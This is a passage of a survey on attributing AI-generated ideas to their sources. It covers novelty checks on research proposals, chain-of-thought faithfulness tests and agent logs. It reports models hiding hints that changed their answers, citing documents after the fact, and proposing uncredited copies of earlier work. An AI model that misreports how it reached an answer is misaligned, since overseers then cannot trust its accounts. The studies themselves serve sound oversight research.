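Developers can also build concepts into a model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which every prediction is an exact sum of contributions from separate parts, so researchers can see which concepts it used. This does not show which documents the model learned those concepts from, and the paper does not claim to estimate causal influence across trillions of tokens.

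### Training a model to name its sources

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) ran a small-scale trial of Huang and Chang's suggestion of tagging training text with its sources. They created 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier. For example, a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

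The researchers trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, with the identifiers included in the text. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the documents and give an identifier after each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half. In the best version, 88.8% of the answers were correct, and for those the model named the right document first 47.3% of the time. The program allowed it to produce only identifiers that existed, so it could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

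The position of the identifier made a large difference. Putting it once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole text and not to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked best, but this increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Putting it once at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

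The model also had to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Repeating a fact in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

*Cite Pretrain* (2025) explicitly trained a model to link content to document identifiers and identifiers to content. This raised the precision and recall of the model's citations by up to 32 percentage points compared with more passive training.

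Both projects teach a model to name a document that supports its answer. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, each fact came from only one original document, so the supporting document was also where the model had learned the fact. When many documents state the same idea, a model could correctly name any of them without having learned the idea from that one in particular.

### What separates documents from ideas

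Some of the remaining obstacles are practical. If TrackStar's storage grew in proportion to the amount of text, OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes. That much storage is expensive, but a large company could afford it. Calculating the gradients would cost more than storing them, and larger models might need less compression, which would increase the storage required.

Most companies do not publish their training data, which may include users' conversations as well as books and web pages. This is also a practical limit on tracing, but only for outsiders. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has access to the full training data, so a company could run it on its own models without publishing the data.

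*DataDignity* shows that when an output paraphrases its source, comparing meanings finds sources that word matching misses, and better methods will probably find more. But better search can't settle whether two texts contain the same idea when people disagree about it, as they do about the two versions of Euclid's method.

This disagreement also limits what a benchmark can test. With enough computing power, researchers could measure a document's effect on a model by retraining the model without it. To do the same for an idea, they would have to remove every document that contains the idea, and so decide what counts as the idea.

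When an idea appears in thousands of training texts, as the moon's diameter does, leaving out any one of them would probably not change the model's output. A more accurate tracing method would only confirm this. Leaving them all out could show only that the model learned the idea from the group, and any division of credit among the individual texts would be a matter of convention.

Training-data attribution, like context attribution, cannot rank a document that the model never received. If a model learned the trapezoidal rule only from modern textbooks, even a perfect ranking would identify the textbooks, not the Babylonian astronomers.

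## Finding out whether an idea is already known

A *novelty check* searches earlier work for texts that resemble a proposed idea, to decide whether the idea is new. This doesn't require knowing what the model drew on, and it can find work that the model never received.

If an older text contains the same idea, whoever proposed it later does not have priority. The match does not show whether the model copied the idea, because the model may have learned it from that text or from a later one that repeats it, or rediscovered it independently. The older text may not be the first source either. A search that finds no match proves even less, since the idea may be new or the search may have missed an older source, as happened with some published AI proofs.

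In most automated checks, a language model turns the idea into search queries, reads the abstracts it finds, and decides whether any are too similar to the idea. More recent instructions ask for more. *InsightPro* (2026), for example, tells an AI agent to search for different terminology and equivalent formulations, and to read the key papers. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reports that an automated system, OpenNovelty, has already written novelty reports on more than 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

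### Experts who went looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers to find the sources of 50 research documents that language models had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them, which were proposals for projects in the researchers' specialities. Ten were papers by the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system, and four were proposals from an earlier study of AI-generated ideas.

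The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the proposed method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and a 4 meant that much of it combined pieces of two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier works' authors to ask whether they agreed.

The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. Another six documents had unconfirmed scores of 4 or 5, and including them would bring the share to 36%. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 documents that the systems' developers had published as showpieces.

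One of the showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answer. Its method matches one in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Both methods collect several answers to the same question and measure how well each pair agrees. The results go into a table called a weighted adjacency matrix in the 2023 paper and a "resonance graph" in the proposal. Lin and colleagues confirmed that the two methods correspond.

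The experts considered only papers from before April 2024, when Claude's training data ends, so the model could have learned the method from Lin and colleagues' paper. The study did not test whether it did.

The instructions pushed the experts towards finding matches. They were told to start from the thought "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research", and each could choose which three of five proposals to examine. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The study also has no comparison group. The same experts would surely have found some sources for doctoral students' proposals if they had searched as hard, but nobody knows how many.

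### Why earlier reviewers rated the ideas as novel

The four older proposals came from Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), who reached a much more favourable result in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

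These reviewers also knew the field, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers that made an idea less novel. But they spent about half an hour on each review and also had to score the idea's feasibility, likely effectiveness and general interest. None of them spotted the paper behind the resonance graph.

Reviewers asked to rate an idea's novelty can answer from memory, so they tend to miss old methods that appear under unfamiliar names. Asking them to name a source instead makes them keep searching. They may then exaggerate a resemblance, but anyone can compare the paper they name with the proposal.

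The two results are also compatible, because one is an average and the other is a count. A quarter of the AI ideas could have close predecessors while the rest seemed new enough to raise the average. The human ideas may also have been easy to beat. Most of the writers thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Claude generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, about 200 of them distinct, and the study used the best ones.

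Novelty ratings are not very stable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, and other experts reviewed the results. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), novelty ratings fell by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and 0.01 for the human ideas. The reviewers of the finished projects had more detail, but their ratings don't show whether they had found earlier versions of the ideas or were simply less impressed.

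### What automated detectors miss

The system that generated the proposals had its own novelty check, which removed only about 1% of them. Gupta and Pruthi therefore tested automated detectors on copies whose sources they knew. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers (Claude refused to do this) and asked two models to recognize them as copies. The table gives the percentage that each model recognized:

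| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| A search engine for academic papers | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| Only its memory | 1.3 | 32.7 |

Both models usually recognized a copy when given the source, but finding the source was harder. GPT-4o scored better from memory, possibly because it had written the disguises. Neither Turnitin, a plagiarism service, nor OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, identified any of the copies in a subset of 36.

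Recognizing a machine's ideas by their character would make the search unnecessary. In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) tested whether this is possible. They took the research problems from 846 computer science papers published before ChatGPT existed and had six models propose their own solutions. Models then summarized both the human and the machine solutions and rewrote the summaries four more times, in styles from highly technical to suitable for a general audience.

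After the first summary, the programs that Shahriar and colleagues trained to separate the two groups had an average F1 score of about 84 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that a program finds with how often it is right when it names that category. After the fifth version, the average had fallen by 25.4 points to about 59. Guessing would score about 50. Versions for a general audience were the hardest to classify.

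Rewording should not change an idea, so a program that recognized ideas should not have lost so much accuracy when the text was reworded. The programs seem to have relied on vocabulary, such as the frequent use of "adaptive" and "hybrid" in the models' summaries. Even a classifier that perfectly separated human ideas from machine ideas would not show whether an idea is new, because both people and machines can produce new or old ideas.

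### Removing the source from the search

All 480 of Gupta and Pruthi's test proposals were copies, so a detector that called everything a copy would have scored 100%. A fair test must also include ideas that the check ought to accept. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one for *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*

The researchers started with 95 papers that appeared after March 2026, too late to be in the training data of the models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each paper into four increasingly disguised proposals, for a total of 380. The lightest disguise only changes "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest starts from a different problem, renames the method and removes the specific numbers, so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work.

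Each check received a proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers, consisting of the source and the older papers most closely related to it. The check should reject the proposal because the source contains the idea. Liu and colleagues then removed the source and ran the check again. Nothing left in the pool contained the idea, so the check should accept the proposal.

A good check should also accept a second set of 400 ideas, which researchers later carried out at least in part. Sonnet generated 3,000 ideas from papers published in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then listed each idea's contributions and compared them with papers from before and after the cutoff. An idea qualified if a later paper had established at least one of its contributions and no earlier paper in the pool had established any.

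Liu and colleagues tested seven existing checks. Six came from systems that generate research ideas, including two versions of the AI Scientist and Si and colleagues' idea generator, whose filter is listed here as the Stanford filter. The seventh, ScholarEval, is a separate tool for evaluating ideas. The last row shows ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own method.

| Check | Disguises rejected, source in pool (of 380) | Disguises rejected, source removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
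|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The Stanford filter compares a proposal with the five most similar papers, one at a time, and rejects it if any comparison comes out as "same problem and approach". It rejected every disguised proposal and identified the right source for 379 of them. When the source was missing, it still rejected 359, because a paper similar to the source was nearly always close enough to the proposal.

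The same filter had removed only 1% of proposals when Gupta and Pruthi ran it. Liu and colleagues used a newer model as the judge and gave it a pool of closely related papers, and either change could lead to more rejections. The strictness of a novelty check evidently varies with the model and the collection of papers used.

Some of the other figures also depend on the set-up. ResearchAgent and ScholarEval give ratings instead of verdicts, so Liu and colleagues had to choose the cut-off. With the best cut-off for these data, ScholarEval would have caught 359 disguises and rejected 29.5% of the later-realised ideas. AutoResearchClaw, which compares only words, caught most of the lightest disguises and none of the others.

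### Scoring an idea one claim at a time

ClaimNov caught 367 disguises and named the source of 366. It begins by having a small model, GPT-4o-mini, split the proposal into a few claims and label each one as a problem, method, result or resource. For each claim, it retrieves similar claims of the same type from the papers in the pool, taking at most one per paper. GPT-4o-mini then rates how fully each older claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest, and calculates:

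coverage = (e₁ + 0.5 × e₂ + 0.25 × e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

novelty = 1 − coverage

Here e₁ is the best match, e₂ the second best, and so on. Each match counts half as much as the one before it. Suppose a claim has three matches with ratings of 5, 3 and 2, which convert to 1, 0.5 and 0.25:

- The top of the fraction is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.3125.
- The bottom is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.
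- Coverage is 1.3125 / 1.75 = 0.75, so novelty is 0.25.

The novelty score can be above zero even when one paper covers the claim completely, as the best match does in this example. If the other two papers were unrelated, with ratings that convert to 0, coverage would fall to 1 / 1.75, or 0.57, and novelty would rise to 0.43. The score therefore depends partly on how many people work on similar things, and an exact copy of an isolated paper can look fairly new.

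ClaimNov scores a whole proposal by taking a weighted average of its claims' novelty scores, in which a problem counts twice as much as a method. In one heavily disguised paper, about a way to keep a model's training stable, two method claims and one result claim scored 0.38 or 0.39. ClaimNov labelled the fourth claim, a plan to try the method on language models and robots, as a problem and scored it 0.75. That raised the overall score to 0.52, even though the original paper was in the pool.

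ClaimNov takes its verdict from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than from this number. Sonnet reads the list of claims, the matches and the abstracts, and rejects the proposal only if a single paper already has the same core problem and core approach. It rejected the disguised paper and named its source, but accepted the proposal when Liu and colleagues removed the source.

The list of claims helped Sonnet distinguish disguises from later-realised ideas. When it read the eight nearest abstracts without the list, it caught slightly more disguises (373 of 380) but rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas. A stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if any central claim was already known, caught all 380 disguises but rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas. Most new research contains something already known, so a check that rejects any proposal with a known part will reject most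 new research.

CoI-Agent did almost as well as ClaimNov on whole proposals. The difference was not statistically significant once Liu and colleagues accounted for many of the test items coming from the same papers. ClaimNov has a clearer advantage with ideas that are only partly old. The researchers added one older paper's contribution to each of 100 ideas that were later realised. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these, and CoI-Agent accepted 76.

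Accepting a mixture is easier than identifying the source of its borrowed part. ClaimNov ranked the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 mixtures, while an ordinary word search with BM25 did so for 74, because the mixtures stated the borrowed contribution openly. On 160 real papers where a reviewer had objected that one of the contributions was already in an earlier work, ClaimNov ranked that work first 21% of the time and a search by meaning did so 37%. Both figures are probably too low, since human annotators found that many of the supposed objections were not about novelty or had the wrong earlier paper attached.

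### Old ideas that nobody disguised

A disguised paper has one source and matches it in every important respect. The ideas models produce in normal use are less clear-cut, and ClaimNov did much worse on them. Opus judged that several hundred of the 3,000 ideas Sonnet generated already existed in a paper in the pool. Liu and colleagues ran ClaimNov on 407 of these, and it rejected 17.7%. Sonnet rejected 55.0% when it read abstracts without the list of claims.

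Opus may have reported matches too readily, so human annotators checked 15 of these ideas and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of the nine. Sonnet without the list rejected seven of them, but it also rejected three of the six that the annotators considered new.

The annotators also checked 45 of the later-realised ideas, which were supposed to be new, and found that 17 already existed in the pool. From this, Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 60% of the full set was new. ClaimNov rejected none of the 17, so part of its very low false-alarm rate comes from accepting old ideas that the test had labelled as new.

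These samples are small, and each judgment required an annotator to compare an idea with 20 abstracts, which is difficult even for experts. But both suggest that ClaimNov is good at catching a close copy of one paper and probably lets through most ideas that resemble earlier work more loosely. Its rule about a single paper is not designed to catch a method assembled from two or three papers, which is what Gupta and Pruthi's score of 4 describes.

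### Rating novelty on a scale

ClaimNov uses Sonnet to check whether any single paper already contains the same idea. Asking a model to rate an idea's novelty on a scale gives worse results. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built the RINoBench benchmark from 1,381 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. For each paper, they wrote a short description of the idea and combined the reviewers' ratings into a score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). The models received the description and about 25 abstracts of related work, so they did not have to search.

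GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with an F1 score of 17.2 averaged over the five categories, but picking a category at random would have scored about 18. The models' scores differed from the reviewers' by about one point on average, and answering 3 every time would have given a smaller average error than any model's. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none identified any of the 15 test ideas that the reviewers considered not novel.

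The models' written explanations were much better than their novelty scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known, so it could list the old parts of an idea and still rate the whole as fairly new. The reviewers' scores are a debatable standard, though Schopf and Färber used only papers on which the reviewers nearly agreed. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.

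The benchmark usually leaves out papers whose reviewers pointed out a predecessor the authors had never heard of, and such cases matter a great deal for priority. The 25 abstracts come from the tested paper's own reference list, and Schopf and Färber dropped any paper whose reviews relied on earlier work that was not on its list.

### Beyond a pool of twenty papers

In Liu and colleagues' test with disguises, the source was always one of at most 20 papers. They acknowledge that pools this small are a weak test of a check's ability to search. When they enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for 40 of the sources, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 heaviest disguises, down from 35. It still almost never rejected a proposal whose source was missing. With the larger pools, CoI-Agent caught 35 of the 40 but also rejected eight proposals whose source had been removed. A real search covers millions of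 papers, and these figures are too few to predict how either check would do at that scale.

A competition at PAN, a series of workshops on text analysis, tested searching on a larger collection (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*). Four language models wrote fake papers, each by merging two to four real ones, and the contestants had to find the sources of 200 fakes among 100,000 papers. The winning team's first ten results included 85% of the sources on average, and its first hundred included 96%. BM25 alone found 58% in the first ten.

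The winners searched for each sentence separately, by words and by meaning, and combined the results. Searching with longer passages worked less well, perhaps because a single sentence is more likely to come from only one source. Word matching probably worked well because the subjects were mostly physics and computer science, whose technical terms tend to stay the same when a text is paraphrased.

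Greiner-Petter and colleagues made the task easier by selecting fakes that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. They also created a less controlled set of 543 fakes by giving a model three papers at once without controlling how much of them it used. The best program they could run found 80% of the supplied papers in its first ten results on this set, but some of those papers may have left no trace in the fakes.

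Even the selected set contained one fake with no visible connection to its sources. The model had received one paper on turning stories into video and another on a type of image-recognition network, but it wrote about digital tools for mental health. No contestant found either paper, and arguably none could have been expected to.

The competition tests searching but not judgment, because every fake has sources and a program never has to conclude that an idea is new. Liu and colleagues mainly test judgment, with very little searching. Multiplying the two success rates would not reliably estimate how often a complete check would succeed, because searching the whole literature turns up far more papers that are nearly the same.

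Both tests also favour sources that share a field and a vocabulary with the new text. Liu and colleagues took their pools from the source's reference list and from recommendations of similar papers, then kept the papers closest to the proposal. A check that used a pool built this way for Mary Tai's article would accept the trapezoidal rule as new. An earlier version of an idea can also appear in the middle of a paper whose abstract doesn't mention it.

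InsightPro's instructions require the agent to search for the same idea under other names, which should help with some of these cases if the agent can come up with the right names. The agent must also record its searches, the closest earlier work and any risks it could not resolve. If the idea later turns out to be old, a reader can at least see where the agent didn't look.

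## Whether a model's own account of its sources can be trusted

A novelty check does not examine how a model arrived at an idea. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model, and it will nearly always name sensible sources. An account of sources is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, and *faithful* if it names what actually changed the output. A model can write a plausible account by choosing papers that resemble its finished text, as may have happened in some of the self-reports that Wang and colleagues collected. Readers therefore can't tell whether an account is faithful just by reading it.

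In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

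That method of adding works, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model could similarly explain where an idea came from by repeating the history people usually give, regardless of which texts it learned the idea from.

### Planting a hint and looking for a mention

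To test whether a model's account is faithful, researchers need to know what changed its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's account mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic used this design on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

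Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorized access to the answer key. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the unauthorized access 79% of the time, but the supposed earlier conversation only 36%.

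DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% this time. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge was more lenient. The choice of judge makes a large difference. The 70% figure comes from using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while keyword rules combined with a panel of three other models gave 83% for the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68% and 99%. In a companion paper, Young (2026) concludes that these rates are not an objective property of a model.

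Models disclose much less in the final answer, the part most people read, than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and 28.6% of the time in their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers.

Training a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning may not make it acknowledge them in its final answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models credit a user's suggestion when, and only when, it affected the answer. The score averages accuracy on cases where the suggestion mattered and cases where it didn't, so a model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.50, the same as guessing. A model trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 0.74 on its reasoning and 0.50 on its final answers.

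Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not always make an account unfaithful. A short text cannot describe everything that happens inside a model, so an account may omit a hint and still be accurate about the rest. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a whole, but it helps less with tracing ideas, because the omitted source may be the one that deserved the credit.

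### Sources that a model is likely to leave out

How often a model acknowledges wrong hints is also a poor guide to whether it will acknowledge a useful paper. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, they will rarely acknowledge the sources that helped them.

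How often models follow a hint without saying so also depends on how much work the hint takes to use. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Dhoot compared hints that state the answer with hints that hide it in a small calculation. All 11 models silently followed the simple hints more often than they picked the same option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the harder hints, it was never more than about 5 points, and models that followed one showed the calculation openly.

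A remembered idea is probably more like a simple hint, because the model only has to repeat it. An idea that takes pages of working is more likely to leave a visible record, but that record may begin with a remembered idea that the model never credits.

Research agents get most of their material through tools, such as a search engine or a program that opens files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether getting information through a tool affects how often models disclose its influence. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and asked for advice on a related matter. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to follow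 it.

Every model stated this less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less open when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they received a summary of it. A researcher's papers and notes are also raw material, although a user's politics and a scientific method are different kinds of influence.

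Gema and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. They measured how often models followed a preference without saying they had decided to, and compared preferences that came from tools with those that came from the user's message. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about following the preference in the user's message.

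A hint can also be placed inside the model's own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought there, for example that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, such thoughts affected the output, but the models would not disclose them. Someone tracing credit needs to know when a name has been left out.

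All of these experiments depend on a cause the researchers chose in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tests models' explanations of ordinary behaviour with counterfactual experiments, which change something about a request and check whether the answer changes. Some of the reasoning it examined contained no false statements but left out important parts of the decision.

### Citations attached after the answer

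When a model cites retrieved documents, its citations are also an account of its sources, at least if readers take them to show where its statements came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause it. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin", then look for a document that agrees and cite it. They call this *post-rationalization*. The citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one.

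To test whether a model's citations show where its answer came from, researchers used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. After the model answered a question, they copied a few of the words it had cited into a different document and asked again. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% if the model had cited it before for something else.

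Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and asked how often it would have cited the altered document anyway. The model usually goes on citing documents that it had already cited for something else, so a raw count of citations to them is almost meaningless. For relevant documents that it had not cited, about one citation in seven followed the copied words on two of the three Wikipedia-based question sets, one in eleven on the third, and only 3% on a set based on other web pages.

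In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. This shows that a few matching words can change a citation. It is weaker evidence that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may have used the article the first time and the added words the second time.

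Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, though the test could detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts made it add a citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on recognising that the document and the question named the same thing, here Uganda. The internal activity at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. The model therefore seems to choose its citations through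 a process that runs alongside answering. But the experiment covered only one small model and very simple facts.

### Separating memory from the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a cited claim comes from the model's weights. They took questions that a model had answered from retrieved passages and changed a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in those passages. For example, they might change the date of an event from 1982 to 1955. If the model then answered 1955, it had used the passages, but if it still answered 1982, it had used its weights.

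Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Among five models of the same family, the rate generally rose with size. It was also higher when the false date was less believable. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century, so the alteration itself sometimes made the model rely on its memory.

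The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims they had made from memory, about as often as for their other claims. A program that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish the two groups. This was partly a flaw in the program, since the cited passages now gave a different date from the claims made from memory, which a careful person would have noticed. In ordinary use, though, the passage and the model's memory would usually agree, so comparing the claim with the passage could not show which of them the model had used.

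Abbas and colleagues also compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages. This was the best signal they tried, and on average it ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They consider this too inaccurate to act on, because it detects what the model knew rather than what it used.

About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers included both the false value from the passage and the correct value from the model's memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never produced such answers. A model can therefore sometimes identify which part of its answer came from a document and which came from memory, at least when the two conflict.

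### How far models can report on their internal states

People are not reliable on this subject either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments, reviewed by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. The survey describes the evidence on models as mixed. Its positive evidence includes a 2025 study in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggested that the model could draw on information that an observer of its behaviour did not have.

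The best-known evidence in the models' favour comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey took the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated task, and asked the model about its internal state. In certain scenarios, models detected the added concept and named it correctly. Some could also use a record of their earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from text that the researcher had inserted into their responses. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best.

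*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) extended this work to six smaller models. Those with about a billion weights did no better than chance, while the ability appeared at two to three billion and generally increased with size. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it is correct, the internal state caused it, the model did not infer that state from text it had already written, and the model represents the state as its own. The study changed models' internal activity while keeping the visible text fixed, and found evidence that the internal states caused the reports.

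Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it is too early to conclude that models can introspect. In one kind of test, models predict labels derived from their own internal activity, but simple programs that see only the input do equally well. In another, models have to detect tampering with their internal states, but they cannot reliably distinguish it from tampering with the input. They may be able to detect that something is unusual without being able to locate it.

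Even if Lindsey is right, these abilities would not reveal where an idea came from. A model that correctly reports that it is "thinking of" trapezoids has described its present state, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this state includes a record of which textbook it learned the trapezoidal rule from during training.

### What a supervisor can learn from the logs

A research agent runs inside a program that carries out its searches, opens its files and passes the text back to it. That program can log each step with a timestamp. The model does not write this log, so it is evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge.

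Suppose an agent proposes the "resonance graph" method and cites the 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun as its inspiration. The log may show that the agent had the method in its notes by step 9 but opened the paper at step 12, too late to get the idea that way. The supervisor should still check the earlier search results, which may have included the paper's abstract, and the messages from the user and other agents. If the paper appears nowhere before step 9, the agent did not get the idea from it during this session.

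If the agent opened the paper at step 5, the paper could have been the source, but the log cannot show that it was. The supervisor could remove the paper and run the agent again several times, though duplicates complicate this, as they do any removal test. The supervisor could also run the agent without search. If the same idea still turns up, the weights were enough to produce it, though the agent may have relied on the paper the first time.

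Logs are also less complete than they look. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found five systems that cited mostly from search results they had not opened. Another system, QUEST, opens many pages, but a separate model reads each one and passes only selected extracts and a short summary to the agent. A supervisor therefore needs the returned text as well as the list of pages to know what reached the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research returns only the finished report and its links through its programming interface, so researchers who use it that way cannot check its browsing.

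A full log still does not connect sources to ideas. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that such records may show what an agent did without showing which source supports which claim. The agent's written reasoning is useful for finding when an idea first appeared. It often seems to show which source led to the idea as well, but the model writes it, so it is another self-report about causes. Several companies also show users only a summary of this reasoning.

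None of these records covers ideas held in the weights. The agent's model could have learned the method in training, from the 2023 paper or from a later text that described it. The idea would then appear in the log as part of the agent's notes, with no relevant search or file before it. The log would look the same if the model had combined the idea from many texts or arrived at it independently.

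## Credit disputes over AI results in mathematics and biology

When an AI company announces a result that resembles someone else's work, the company usually holds the logs and training data that could explain the resemblance. Outsiders have to reason from what is public. There are four explanations to test in each case:

- The model may have recalled or looked up published work. A text containing the idea must then predate the result, and the model must have had some way to receive it.
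- The model may have drawn on private material, such as a draft that someone had typed into a chatbot. The draft must already have contained the idea, and some route must lead from it to the model.
- People may have steered the model towards the idea, which their prompts would show.
- The model may have rediscovered the idea independently. This is the hardest to establish, because it means ruling out the other three.

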